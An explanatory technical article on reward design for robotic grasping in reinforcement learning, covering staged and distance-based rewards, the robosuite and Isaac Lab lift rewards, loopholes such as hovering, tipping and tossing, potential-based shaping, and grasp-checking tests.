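# Staged and distance-based rewards for robotic grasping and dexterous manipulation

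## The grasping task and what its reward has to do

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, a formula gives each moment a score, called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the machine's behaviour so that high-scoring actions become more common. Engineers use it to teach robot arms to pick things up, usually in a physics simulator first, because a simulated arm can fail many times without breaking anything.

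Picking up an object takes several steps, and an untrained arm almost never completes them all by accident. Designers therefore tend to reward parts of the task as well as the whole, such as bringing the gripper near the object, gripping it, and raising it. A staged reward gives credit for each phase, while a distance-based reward grows as the gripper gets closer to the object. Many grasping rewards are both. They often work, but an arm that earns reward for part of the task can sometimes score well by never finishing it.

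### One arm, one cube

In the simplest version of the task, a robot arm picks up a cube from a table. *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz, 2026) uses this version in robosuite, a simulation framework for robot learning. A Panda arm with a two-finger gripper had to grasp the cube and raise it 10 cm.

At every step the arm's controller receives an observation, which here is a list of numbers giving the position and orientation of the gripper, the positions and speeds of the fingers, and the position and orientation of the cube. (Other set-ups supply camera images, which makes the problem harder.) The controller then outputs an action made up of seven numbers. Six of them shift and turn the gripper slightly, and the seventh moves the fingers. The policy is the learned rule that maps observations to actions. Nouri and colleagues used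 a small neural network as the policy and trained it by adjusting its weights.

An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting state to a time limit or an ending condition. Nouri and colleagues allowed 200 steps per episode. The default in robosuite is 1,000 steps at 20 per second, or 50 seconds of simulated time. The cube starts in a different place each episode, so a policy cannot succeed by repeating one memorised motion.

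The learning algorithm tries to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Usually it counts later rewards for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the second, and so on. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, the value Nouri and colleagues used, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37, and a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to at most 1/(1 − γ) = 100, however long it continues. Discounting favours a policy that lifts the cube early over one that lifts it later.

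Training aims to increase the return, but whether the arm can do the job is measured by the success rate, the share of test episodes in which the cube ends up where it should. Nouri and colleagues trained one policy on a reward with three parts: a penalty equal to the distance between gripper and cube, a reward for new progress in height, and a bonus of 5 for success. They repeated the training fifteen times with different random seeds. Fourteen runs reached the required success rate, after about 292,000 steps on average, and one still had not after a million. The mean final success rate was 0.914. Since the worst run scored zero, the other fourteen must have averaged about 0.98. These success rates are much more useful than an average return for judging whether the policy works.

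### Why not pay only for success

The obvious reward for this task is 1 when the cube is lifted and 0 otherwise. A reward like this, which is nonzero only when the task's success condition holds, is called a sparse reward. Its advantage is that the robot can't get any reward without completing the task.

The problem arises at the start of training, when the policy acts more or less at random. The learning algorithm improves the policy by comparing behavior that earned more reward with behavior that earned less. If every episode returns zero, a motion that nearly closed the gripper on the cube scores the same as one that went nowhere near it, so the algorithm has no difference to learn from and the policy doesn't change.

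Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, tested a policy that picked its actions uniformly at random on three simulated tasks for a Sawyer arm (putting a block in a bin, a lid on a box and a peg in a hole). On each task, the policy took 75 million steps over 600,000 episodes and never succeeded, so its chance of success per episode is very probably below 1 in 200,000. Random actions should succeed more often at lifting a cube, because these tasks also require moving the object to a particular place, but the experiment doesn't show how much more often.

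A made-up example shows why rewarding partial progress helps. Suppose a random policy has a 1% chance of reaching the cube in an episode, a 1% chance of gripping it once there, and a 1% chance of raising it once gripped. It would complete all three steps once in a million episodes on average, so 600,000 episodes would more likely than not contain no success. If each step is rewarded separately, the policy can learn to reach after a few hundred episodes, then practise gripping, then lifting, so the waits for each step add together instead of multiplying.

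A dense reward varies at nearly every step and so signals partial progress. Nouri and colleagues used one, and their policy learned in a few hundred thousand steps. The two experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly, but the gap in the number of steps is large.

A robot can learn these tasks without rewards for partial progress. Liu and colleagues, who reported the random-policy figures to show how hard their tasks were, solved them with a method that uses no reward function, only one example of the goal state. Averaged over seeds, its first success came after 3,197 attempts on the box task, 9,329 on the bin task and 15,895 on the peg task. Still, the random-policy figures show that something has to direct the search. A dense reward is the most common choice, but it can fail in its own ways.

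### The robosuite Lift reward, number by number

The cube-lifting task that ships with robosuite is called Lift, and its reward is short enough to work through completely. By default it is sparse and pays only for a lifted cube. An option turns on the dense version, for which robosuite's documentation lists three reward terms:

- reaching, between 0 and 1, which encourages the arm to approach the cube;
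- grasping, which is 0.25 if the arm is grasping the cube and 0 if not;
- lifting, which is 1 if the arm has lifted the cube and 0 if not.

The three add up to at most 2.25. The software divides the total by 2.25, so the highest possible score at the default scale is 1 per step.

*Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning* (2020), a study that trained policies on this task with a modified reward, gives the reaching term as 1 − tanh(10d), where d is the distance in metres between the centres of the gripper and the cube. The term is 1 when the centres coincide and close to zero by 30 cm. The paper defines success as raising the cube 4 cm off the table.

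The documentation gives two values for lifting the cube. Lifting adds 1 in the list of terms, but the sparse version gives a reward of 2.25 for it. The likely explanation is in robosuite's sample code for a related task, in which two arms lift a pot. That code tests for success first and gives the full reward if the test passes. It adds up the partial terms only if the test fails. The 2020 study also gives a flat 2.25 for a lifted block. Testing for success first and adding up the terms produce the same reward when the cube is between the fingertips, since 1 + 0.25 + 1 = 2.25. The results differ if the cube is in mid-air with the gripper nowhere near it. After scaling, adding up the terms would give about 0.44, while testing for success first would give the full 1.

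The table prices four behaviours, each kept up for a whole episode of 1,000 steps.

| Behaviour | Sum of terms | Reward per step | Total over 1,000 steps | Return with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idling 30 cm from the cube | 0.005 | 0.002 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Hovering, open fingers around the cube | 1 | 0.44 | 444 | 44 |
| Gripping the cube without lifting it | 1.25 | 0.56 | 556 | 56 |
| Holding the cube up | 2.25 | 1 | 1,000 | 100 |

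Hovering means staying close to the object to collect the distance reward without grasping it. It earns at most 0.44, when the gripper is perfectly centred, and 0.36 when the gripper is 2 cm off centre.

Under the sparse reward, the first three rows would all be zero. Under the dense reward, every row is above zero, even idling, and a policy that has learned only to place its open fingers around the cube earns 44% of the maximum. The return climbing from 2 to 444 during training would look like steady improvement, while the success rate stayed at zero.

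Return can even rank a failure level with a success. Take a policy that hovers for 800 steps and then lifts the cube, ignoring the moment it takes to close the fingers. Its total is 800 × 0.444 + 200 × 1, or 556. A policy that grips the cube for the entire episode and never raises it also gets 556. One succeeds every time and the other never does. (Discounting makes it worse, because the late lift then counts for almost nothing.)

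### Two demands on the reward

A reward for this task must meet two requirements. It must guide exploration, so that a clumsy policy can find small changes that increase its reward and lead towards the lift. It must also be highest for the intended task, so that no other behaviour scores as much. The sparse reward meets the second requirement almost by definition but often fails the first. Dense rewards exist to meet the first, but each term they add could let some other behaviour score as much as the intended task.

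To provide guidance, robosuite's dense rewards are meant to be "(mostly) non-negative and non-decreasing along trajectories that solve the task". Lift meets this standard reasonably well. The reward rises slightly with each centimetre the gripper moves closer to the cube, and closing the fingers on the cube adds 0.11 per step. The guidance is weakest during the lift itself, because raising the cube by one centimetre adds nothing and the extra 0.44 arrives only when the cube passes the height threshold. This may not matter much, since the threshold is low enough to cross in a few upward movements.

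Other designs leave wider gaps in the reward signal. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which examines training set-ups that language models wrote for robots, lists "sparse or delayed task signals" among their faults. Many of the generated lifting rewards counted height only after a yes-or-no grasp check had passed. Such a reward is dense during the approach but then gives no signal until the grip passes the check. This is more a trade-off than a mistake, because rewarding height without requiring a grasp would also reward the arm for flipping or throwing the cube.

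Lift also meets the second requirement, at least in principle. The reward reaches its maximum of 1 only while the cube is raised, and the episode runs its full length whether or not the arm succeeds. A policy therefore maximizes its total reward by lifting the cube quickly and keeping it up.

The fixed episode length matters because ending an episode on success can reward a policy for delaying that success. SAPIEN's *Basic Manipulation*, a tutorial for another robot simulator, builds nearly the same task, but it gives a bonus of 100 and ends the episode when the cube rises past 2 cm. Its reward also includes 1 − tanh(10d) and a height term that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the cube goes up those 2 cm. The highest-scoring behaviour under this reward is to hold the cube just below the line. In a 1,000-step episode, the height term alone would then add up to nearly 1,000, against little more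 than 100 for crossing the line straight away. With γ = 0.99, the height term and the bonus are worth almost the same, but the distance term keeps adding reward while the arm waits, so waiting still scores higher. This is a calculation rather than an observed result, as the tutorial only shows the arm making random movements.

*HACMan++* (2024) deals with the same problem by subtracting the largest possible reward from the reward at every step. Its lifting task comes from ManiSkill2, another benchmark suite, and success ends the episode. Each step before success therefore earns a negative reward, and the policy can stop accumulating these only by finishing the task. With the Lift numbers, hovering would earn -0.56 per step and gripping without lifting -0.44. This method works only if success ends the episode. Where episodes have a fixed length, as in robosuite, the subtraction lowers every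 policy's return by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged.

Nouri and colleagues ran into this problem with an earlier version of their reward, which gave points for the cube's absolute height at each step. The policy learned to hold the cube partway up and collect those points without ever completing the lift. They changed the term to reward only new progress, max(0, x − x_max), where x is the current progress and x_max is the most the policy has reached so far in the episode. In the final version, progress runs from 0 to 1 and the term has a weight of 10, so it gives 10 points in total for a full lift, however long that takes, and nothing more for waiting halfway. An absolute version with the same weight would have given 500 points for 100 steps at half height, compared with a success bonus of 5.

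Even a reward that passes both tests can leave a policy stuck, because learning algorithms improve a policy by small changes and may never reach the maximum. The usual sign is a low success rate despite high partial rewards. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024) describes a system in which a language model writes reward code, reads the training statistics and revises the code. In one round on a task of lifting a cube by 20 cm, the grasping term averaged 77.25 and the success rate was 0%. The arm had learned to grip the cube reliably but not to lift it. The model then increased the lifting reward and made it proportional to height.

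## Distance terms that draw the gripper to the object

Almost every dense grasping reward contains a distance term, but the formula varies. The robosuite Lift reward, for example, uses 1 − tanh(10d), where d is the distance between the gripper and the object. The formula affects how far from the object the gripper can start and still get useful guidance, and how much reward a policy can earn by hovering near the object without grasping it.

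### The common formulas

In the formulas below, d is the distance in metres from gripper to object and k is a number the designer picks to set the scale.

- **Negative distance, −d.** Each centimetre closer adds 0.01, wherever the gripper is.
- **Negative squared distance, −d².** Moving from 30 cm to 29 cm adds 0.0059, but moving from 2 cm to 1 cm adds only 0.0003. The guidance is weakest where the gripper needs the most precision.
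- **1 − tanh(kd).** This runs from 0 far away to 1 at the object. It is close to a straight line near the object and levels off at a distance.
- **Exponential decay, e^(−kd).** This also runs from 0 to 1, but it levels off more slowly. With k = 10, a centimetre at 30 cm is still worth 0.005, about five times as much as under 1 − tanh(10d).
- **Decrease in distance, d before the action minus d after it.** The robot earns reward for moving closer, loses the same amount for moving away and gets nothing for staying still.

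The table lists 1 − tanh(kd) and its slope at four distances. The slope is roughly how much reward the gripper would gain by moving one centimetre closer.

| Distance | 1 − tanh(5d) | Slope per cm | 1 − tanh(10d) | Slope per cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 0.095 | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| 10 cm | 0.538 | 0.039 | 0.238 | 0.042 |
| 5 cm | 0.755 | 0.047 | 0.538 | 0.079 |
| 2 cm | 0.900 | 0.050 | 0.803 | 0.096 |

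With k = 10, the term is nearly flat at 30 cm. A centimetre of progress there adds a thousandth of a point, which is easy to lose among other variation between steps. With k = 5, the same centimetre adds nine times as much, but the slope close to the object is half as steep. The two slopes are equal at about 11 cm. If the gripper starts far away, the smaller k would work better, as would the sum of two terms with different scales.

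In *Beyond Pick-and-Place*, Lee, Devin and colleagues (2021) trained a robot arm to stack oddly shaped objects using a variant with a squared tanh, scaled so that the reaching term falls to 0.05 at 15 cm. Squaring flattens the curve near the object. By my calculation from their formula, the slope is about 0.11 per cm at 5 cm but only 0.02 per cm at half a centimetre. That probably does little harm, because a bonus for closing the fingers takes over once the reaching term passes 0.9, about 2.3 cm from the object.

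A steep slope makes the reward more sensitive to errors when the robot estimates the distance from a camera. In *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning*, the position estimate was off by about 1.4 cm on average. Near the block, with k = 10, an error of that size along the line of approach can change the reward by more than 0.1. The study compared a policy trained on this noisy reward throughout with one that switched to a sparse reward partway through training. On a simple reaching task, the switch raised the final episode reward by about 10, but both policies reached the block in every test.

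### Which two points to measure between

The distance term measures how far a point on the robot is from a point on the object. For a two-finger gripper, the point on the robot is usually the pinch point between the fingertips, also called the tool centre point. When this point is at the centre of a small cube, the cube is between the fingers and the gripper only has to close.

Measuring distance from a point in the palm works much less well. Suppose this point is 10 cm behind the pinch point. In a correct grasp it is then 10 cm from the cube's centre, and the reward, 1 − tanh(10d), is 0.24. If the gripper instead lies on its side on top of the cube, the point might be only 6 cm from the centre, and this useless posture gets a reward of 0.46, almost twice as much.

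The choice of target point on the object also matters. The centre is easy to define, but the gripper can reach it only with its fingers open on either side of the object. A closed gripper pressed against the face of a 5 cm cube is still 2.5 cm from the centre and earns 0.76. *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning* used a closed gripper for its reaching task, so it gave the full reward of 1 anywhere within 3 cm of the centre.

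Rewarding proximity to the centre of a long object favours a grip in the middle. One of the objects in Lee and colleagues' stacking task is 15 cm long and needs a secure central grip. A gripper at its end would be 7.5 cm from the centre, where their reaching term gives about 0.37 and the closing bonus is unavailable. The centre is a good target for this object, but it would be a bad one for a door or a saucepan, where the robot should go to the handle.

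Sometimes the distance should be measured to a particular face of the object. In *Learning Pregrasp Manipulation of Objects from Ungraspable Poses* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), the boxes lay flat and were too wide for the gripper, so the robot had to push the box against a wall and tilt it up for a second arm to grasp. The reward combined the negative distance from the surface of the robot's ball-shaped tip to the front face of the box with a reward for the tilt. Measuring to the centre could have taught the robot to press down on the top instead. If a box is 20 cm long and 5 cm high, its centre is 10 cm behind the front face but only 2.5 cm below the top, so the tip would get closest to the centre from above.

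Even with a well-chosen pair of points, a distance term ignores the direction of approach. Every gripper position 5 cm from the cube's centre earns the same reward, whether the fingers straddle the cube or point away from it. Some of the objects in Lee and colleagues' task have slanted sides where a grip fails, but the reaching term does not account for this. Designers have to cover the angle with another term or let the policy learn it through the grasp and lift rewards. The same kind of mistake can occur later in the task. In one well-known case, a robot rewarded for the height of a Lego brick's underside learned to flip the brick over. Hands with many fingers usually need a separate distance for each fingertip.

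### Hovering

All of these formulas except the decrease in distance give their reward again at every step, so hovering in Lift earns 44% of the maximum. This matters more because a clumsy grasp can knock the cube away and lose the distance reward. With the Lift numbers, a discount of 0.99 and a long episode, hovering is worth about 44 from any point onwards and holding the cube up about 100. If a failed attempt knocks the cube off the table, so that the policy earns nothing afterwards, an attempt is worth making only if it succeeds more than 44% of the time. A policy that succeeds one time in five would average 20 by trying and 44 by hovering. Training would therefore make attempts rarer, and without attempts the policy can't get better at grasping.

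The threshold depends heavily on how much reward a failed attempt loses. If the cube only rolls a little way and the gripper is back in place after 20 steps, an attempt is worth making at a success rate of about 13%. Larger rewards for lifting also lower the threshold. If only success is rewarded, there is no threshold, because a policy that never tries earns nothing.

Writing the term as −d doesn't solve the problem. Hovering then earns about zero, but losing the cube brings a penalty at every later step, so a failed attempt lowers the return just as much. Negative rewards also add a risk, because if a collision ends the episode, a policy that can't reach the object can reduce its total penalty by crashing.

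Another solution is to give the distance reward to a separate policy from the one that has to lift. *Learning by Playing* (Riedmiller, Hafner et al., 2018) trained several policies side by side, each with its own simple reward. On a real arm, one policy earned reward for getting close to a brick, two others for opening and closing the fingers, and another only for lifting. The lifting policy learned from the experience that all of them collected, but it had no incentive to hover because being near the brick earned it nothing. After about 1,200 episodes, or 10 hours, it lifted the brick in all of about 50 test trials.

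### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to keep the guidance of a distance reward without making it worthwhile to hover. The designer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, which scores how promising each state is. The robot then receives the task's own reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the state before the action, s′ is the state after it and γ is the discount. Any of the distance formulas that depend only on the current position can serve as Φ.

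To see why this works, add up the shaping rewards over an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, discounting each one as the return does:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and every other potential in between. Only the two ends are left:

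γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero when the episode ends, the total shaping reward is −Φ(s₀). This depends only on where the robot started, so shaping shifts every policy's return from a given start by the same amount, and the best policy without shaping is still the best with it. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of shaping will change the best policy in some environment.

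In this example, Φ = 1 − tanh(10d), γ = 0.99 and the episode lasts 200 steps. The gripper starts 30 cm from the cube, where Φ is 0.005. After 20 steps it reaches the cube, where Φ is 1, and hovers there until the episode ends.

| Part of the episode | Discounted shaping reward |
|---|---|
| Approach, 20 steps | +0.813 |
| Hovering, 179 steps at 0.99 × 1 − 1 = −0.01 each | −0.683 |
| Final step, when the potential drops to zero | −0.135 |
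| Total | −0.005 |

A gripper that stayed 30 cm away for the whole episode would also get −0.005. Moving closer still earns reward at the time, which guides learning, but hovering afterward gradually cancels that reward. With the plain distance reward, the same hovering would have earned about 68.

Attempting a grasp also no longer risks lowering the total shaping reward. From the hovering position, the remaining shaping rewards add up to −1 whatever the policy does. It can lose 0.01 a step by staying, or the whole amount at once by knocking the cube away. Any chance of success therefore makes a grasp worth trying.

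### Where the guarantee stops

The discount in F has to match the one in the return. It is tempting to drop it and reward the plain gain, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). (With Φ = −d, this is the decrease in distance from the list above.) Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, worked out what happens then. Over a long episode the total becomes

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

The bracketed term rewards being in a good state and is added up over every step, just like the plain distance reward. If γ is 0.99, it is 1% as large as that reward. In the cube example, hovering now brings no penalty, while knocking the cube away brings a penalty of 1. If a successful lift earns a bonus of 1 and there is no second chance after a failure, an attempt is worth making only if it succeeds more than half the time.

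Tan and colleagues describe the result as a reward for stagnation. I think this is true only when the next move is risky, since finishing the task still brings the highest progress score. Many manipulation steps are risky, though, and their experiment fits this account. They trained real robots on tasks such as inserting a block, using a model's estimates of progress from camera images. On three of the tasks, the average success rate was 85.0% with potential-based shaping and 41.3% without it. The robots trained without it reached "good-enough" states and stayed there. This resembles hovering, although the potential was a learned estimate of progress rather than a distance.

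A worse mistake is to reward moves towards the goal without penalizing moves away from it. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), include the standard example, a simulated bicycle that learned to ride in circles. A gripper could similarly collect reward by backing away from the cube and approaching it again.

Shaping can also favor the wrong outcome if an episode ends in a state with nonzero potential. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two exits. One is worth 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other is worth nothing and has a potential of 1,000. No later step takes the potential back, so the agent gets about 1,000 for the worthless exit and 110 for the other. Setting the potential to zero in every final state fixes this. According to Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness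 of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, the rule also applies when an episode stops at a time limit. Without it, a hovering policy in the cube example would keep about 0.13 in shaping reward after 200 steps, or about 0.6 if episodes lasted 50 steps.

Even when shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, the robot may not find it quickly. Many learning algorithms keep Q-values, estimates of the return from taking each action in each state. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that adding potential-based shaping has the same effect on learning as adding Φ to the initial Q-values. The potential therefore gives the learner a better or worse first guess, which it still has to improve through training.

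Müller and Kudenko showed how much learning can depend on the initial Q-values. In a 25-by-25 grid world, they used the best possible potential, the true value of each state. The learner learned quickly when the Q-values started at 0 or 0.01, but when they started at −1 or 1, it still hadn't settled on a good route after 100,000 steps.

They also point out that small improvements can get a negative reward, which happens whenever the potential rises by less than (1 − γ)/γ × Φ(s). With the cube example's numbers, a gripper 2 cm from the cube must move about 0.8 mm closer in a single step to get a positive reward. At 20 steps per second, any approach slower than about 1.7 cm per second is penalized, even though the task may need careful movement near the object.

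### Why most rewards still pay for position

Despite the guarantee that comes with potential-based shaping, the usual grasping rewards are still based on the gripper's current position, probably largely for convenience. A simulator can compute 1 − tanh(10d) from the current state alone. Potential-based shaping also needs the previous state and the discount, which is normally part of the learning algorithm, not the simulator.

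Designers may also feel that they don't need shaping. In Lift, the policy that earns the most reward is already the one they want, so training only has to find it. In the last part of the task, they even want to reward position, because the cube should stay in the air. Shaping also adds nothing to the total reward, so the designer still has to write a separate reward for success, and the robot still has to reach it.

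*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares the two approaches for humanoid walking. Direct tests are harder to find in manipulation, where recent work often adopts potential-based shaping for its guarantee. For example, *Beyond Pixels* (2026) uses it on real robots so that the extra reward can't introduce reward hacking.

Müller and Kudenko (2026) give the closest example in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. They showed pairs of images to a vision language model, asked which image was nearer the goal, and trained a scoring function on the answers. Their method used the score as a potential. An earlier method, RL-VLM-F, uses the same kind of score directly as a reward at every step. They added the success reward to RL-VLM-F to make the comparison fair.

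The two did about equally well at opening a window and a microwave. On three other tasks (pressing a button, turning on a stove burner and flipping a light switch), the direct reward made it harder to learn a good policy. The image model was no more accurate than chance for opening a drawer and a door. On those two tasks, the potential still gave slightly better results than the success reward alone, while the direct reward could do worse than no guidance. This is good evidence that a potential does less damage when the score is wrong. It is weaker evidence about how the two compare when a simulator measures the distance accurately.

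They also compared their method with hand-written dense rewards, which do use accurate distances. The potential led to a good policy faster on the button task, but the hand-written reward worked better on the drawer and door tasks. Since the potential was learned from poor answers on those two tasks, the comparison doesn't show which form of reward is better.

In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rank camera images in the same order as the hand-written rewards of Meta-World+, a set of simulated arm tasks. They then used the model's output as a potential on top of a success reward. In tests on eight tasks, with up to a million training steps, most tasks were solved with the hand-written reward or the learned potential but not with the success reward alone. The assembly task wasn't solved with any of the three. They note that the usual guarantee that adding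 a potential leaves the optimal policy unchanged doesn't strictly hold in their set-up, because a camera image can hide part of the state.

For a designer of grasping rewards, the most useful experiment would be to train policies to lift a cube with the same 1 − tanh(10d), once as a reward for position and once as a potential, and count how many in each case end up hovering near the cube without lifting it.

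## Checking that a lifted object is really held

Once the gripper has reached the cube, the reward has to cover lifting it. The simplest lift term depends only on the object's height. It can be a fixed amount above a height threshold, such as 15 per step whenever the cube's centre is more than 4 cm above the table, or it can grow with height. Neither version takes the gripper into account, so raising the object without grasping it earns the same reward as a grasp.

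### Raising an object without a grasp

A two-finger gripper can do this in several ways:

- Tipping. "Height" usually means the height of the object's centre, and tilting an object raises its centre. A 5 cm cube has its centre at 2.5 cm when it lies flat, 3.5 cm when it balances on an edge and 4.3 cm on a corner. A box 15 cm long and 5 cm thick goes from 2.5 cm to 7.5 cm when it stands on end.
- Wedging. The gripper pushes the object against a wall or the side of a bin until it tilts or climbs.
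- Scooping. The fingers slide under the object and carry it on top.
- Batting or tossing. The arm knocks or flicks the object into the air.

Tipping is a documented exploit, since the robot that flipped a Lego brick was collecting a height reward. Wedging is at least learnable, because Sun and colleagues deliberately trained a robot to push a box against a wall and tilt it. Scooping and tossing are inferred here from the formula, and how much reward they would earn depends on the numbers used.

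Some task settings prevent or discourage tipping an object to make it count as lifted, without changing the lift term. In the cube-stacking task of Isaac Gym, an older NVIDIA simulator, the reward code reproduced in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025) counts a cube as lifted when its height minus its edge length exceeds 4 cm. The centre of a 5 cm cube must therefore rise above 9 cm, which tipping cannot achieve. The cuboid-picking task in *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation* (2026) includes the block's deviation from upright in one of its reward terms, so tipping the block reduces the reward.

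A speed limit can rule out tossing. *SKILLS* (Vezzani, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) rewarded a simulated arm for getting a 4 cm cube to a height of 18 cm, regardless of how it got there. But the arm could move no faster than 5 cm per second, and an object thrown upward at that speed rises only about a tenth of a millimetre.

### The Isaac Lab lift reward

Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's current framework for robot learning, has a lifting task that several other projects have adapted. A Franka Panda arm must pick up a cube and carry it to a target in mid-air. In the table, d is the distance from the gripper to the cube, D is the distance from the cube to the target, and z is the height of the cube's centre, all in metres.

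| Term | Formula | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 1 − tanh(d/0.1) | 1 |
| Lifting | 1 if z > 0.04, otherwise 0 | 15 |
| Coarse tracking | 1 − tanh(D/0.3) if z > 0.04, otherwise 0 | 16 |
| Fine tracking | 1 − tanh(D/0.05) if z > 0.04, otherwise 0 | 5 |
| Change in action | squared difference from the previous action | −0.0001 |
| Joint speed | sum of squared joint speeds | −0.0001 |

The two penalties grow to −0.1 later in training. Both tracking terms are gated, which means they count toward the reward only while a condition holds. The condition here is height, and no term checks for contact.

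The height gate on tracking does block one exploit, which is pushing the cube instead of lifting it. Suppose the target is 30 cm above the table and the cube lies 20 cm to one side of the spot below it. Without the gate, the arm could raise the coarse tracking term from about 3.0 to 4.4 per step by sliding the cube to that spot. That gain is larger than the entire reaching term.

The robot can still toss the cube. If the cube's centre peaks at a height h above the 4 cm line, it stays above the line for 2√(2h/g) seconds, where g is 9.81 m/s². A toss that peaks at 14 cm (h = 0.1 m) keeps the centre above the line for 0.29 seconds, or 14 steps at the task's 50 steps per second. A toss that peaks at 30 cm keeps it there for 23 steps.

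The next table compares behaviours over 200 steps, starting when the gripper reaches the cube. The target is directly over the cube, 30 cm above the tabletop, and the totals exclude the two penalties.

| Behaviour | Steps above the line | Reward per step above the line | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hovering | 0 | – | 200 |
| Hovering, then a toss to 14 cm | 14 | 22 | 490 |
| Hovering, then a toss to 30 cm | 23 | 28 | 830 |
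| Propping the cube up just above the line | 200 | 21 | 4,100 |
| Holding the cube at the target | 200 | 37 | 7,400 |

So a small toss at the end of the episode more than doubles the reward for hovering. The penalties would not prevent it, even at their later weights, because swinging three joints at 2 radians per second incurs a penalty of 1.2 per step, and a flick takes only a few steps.

Still, a toss earns less than a tenth of the reward for a proper lift in the first case and about a ninth in the second. Reward also grows with time in the air, so a policy that starts by tossing the cube can earn more by holding it. Propping is the bigger weakness, because a cube that rests on top of the fingers, or leans on something with its centre above the line, earns more than half the maximum reward for as long as it stays there.

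The lifting term can even reward an arm that has done nothing to the cube. In NVIDIA's *Environment Setup and Validation*, a guide to a version of this task, the cube starts with its centre at 5.5 cm, already above the 4 cm lifting threshold. The guide's log from the first training iteration, when the policy is still acting at random, gives a lifting reward of 0.105. The reaching reward is 0.0000, so the gripper was nowhere near the cube.

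The cube was probably falling onto the table. Isaac Lab's log divides each term's total by the 5-second episode limit, so 0.105 corresponds to about 0.035 seconds above the line, or just under two steps. A cube dropped from 5.5 cm takes 0.055 seconds to fall to 4 cm, which would count for two steps. The fall does little harm to training, because every policy gets the same small bonus, but it would distort a success rate that counted any episode where the cube was ever above the line.

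### Tests for a grasp

A grasp check tests whether the object counts as held, usually based on contacts or contact forces. Common checks range from very loose to fairly strict, and each has its own loopholes.

The loosest check is for any contact between the gripper and the object. *Learning Reward for Physical Skills using Large Language Model* (Zeng and Xu, 2023) used it in a sparse lifting reward, which was 1 when the gripper touched the object and the object did not touch the floor. A tossed object earns nothing once it leaves the gripper, but an object balanced on top of the fingers or pinned against a wall by the gripper still earns the reward.

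A stricter check requires contact on both fingers. In robosuite, the grasping term requires the object to touch the pads on both sides of the gripper. *Motion Planner Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation in Obstructed Environments* (2020) uses a similar rule for a Sawyer arm that has to lift an object out of a box. But even very light contact can pass this check, so a cube lodged loosely between the fingers counts as held even if it would slip out during the lift.

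The next step is to measure force and its direction. The cube-picking task in ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.pick_cube* does this with a function named is_grasping. For the Panda gripper, the function by default requires a contact force of at least 0.5 newtons on each finger, at no more than 85 degrees from the direction in which the finger closes. A cube lying on top of the fingers presses straight down, at 90 degrees to the closing direction, so it fails the check.

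At 85 degrees, though, only 9% of the force acts in the closing direction. The force threshold doesn't guarantee a firm grip either. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, two fingers pressing with 0.5 newtons each can hold up about 50 grams. A heavier cube would pass the check on the table but slip when the arm rises.

Another approach is to test whether the fingers have closed partway and stopped, since an object between them keeps them from closing fully. This needs no contact sensor, and according to a comment in the ManiSkill code, people use it on real robots. The test fails for very thin objects, which let the fingers close almost completely. If the policy controls the finger opening directly, it can also pass the test by stopping the fingers halfway with nothing between them.

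Checking contact force and finger closure together works better than checking either alone, but a poorly chosen closure threshold can reject a good grip. In *FOCUS*, Grigorov, Darvish and Vijaykumar (2026) trained a simulated arm to pick up a block and place it at a target. Their check required a contact force above 0.3 newtons and fingers at least half closed. On a gripper that opens to 8 cm, half closed is a 4 cm gap, so a firm grip on a 5 cm cube would fail the check.

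The force half of that test may also be easier to pass than it looks. If the object contact sensor that the code reads measures the total contact force on the block, as its name suggests, the reading includes the support force from the table. Any block heavier than about 30 grams would then pass the force test while lying untouched on the table, and the result would depend only on the finger test.

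Finally, a check can compare the object's motion with the gripper's. If the gripper rises 5 cm and the object rises with it without shifting relative to the fingers, the gripper is probably holding it. This rules out tosses and loose grips that slip. It still accepts a scooped object, which also moves with the gripper, so it works best alongside a test of force direction. The check also has to require some movement, because a motionless gripper beside a stationary cube stays at a constant distance from it.

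### Gating the lift on the grasp

The designer can then multiply the lift term by the result of the check, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so the robot gets a reward for height only when the object is in its grip.

Some rewards check distance instead of contact. MotrixLab's *Franka Lift Cube*, a task much like Isaac Lab's, gives its lifting reward only when the cube is above 4 cm and within 5 cm of the gripper. A tossed cube therefore stops producing reward once it is more than 5 cm from the gripper. But a 5 cm cube resting on closed fingertips has its centre only about 2.5 cm from them, so the robot can still get the reward by scooping. The task's tracking rewards also require a successful grasp.

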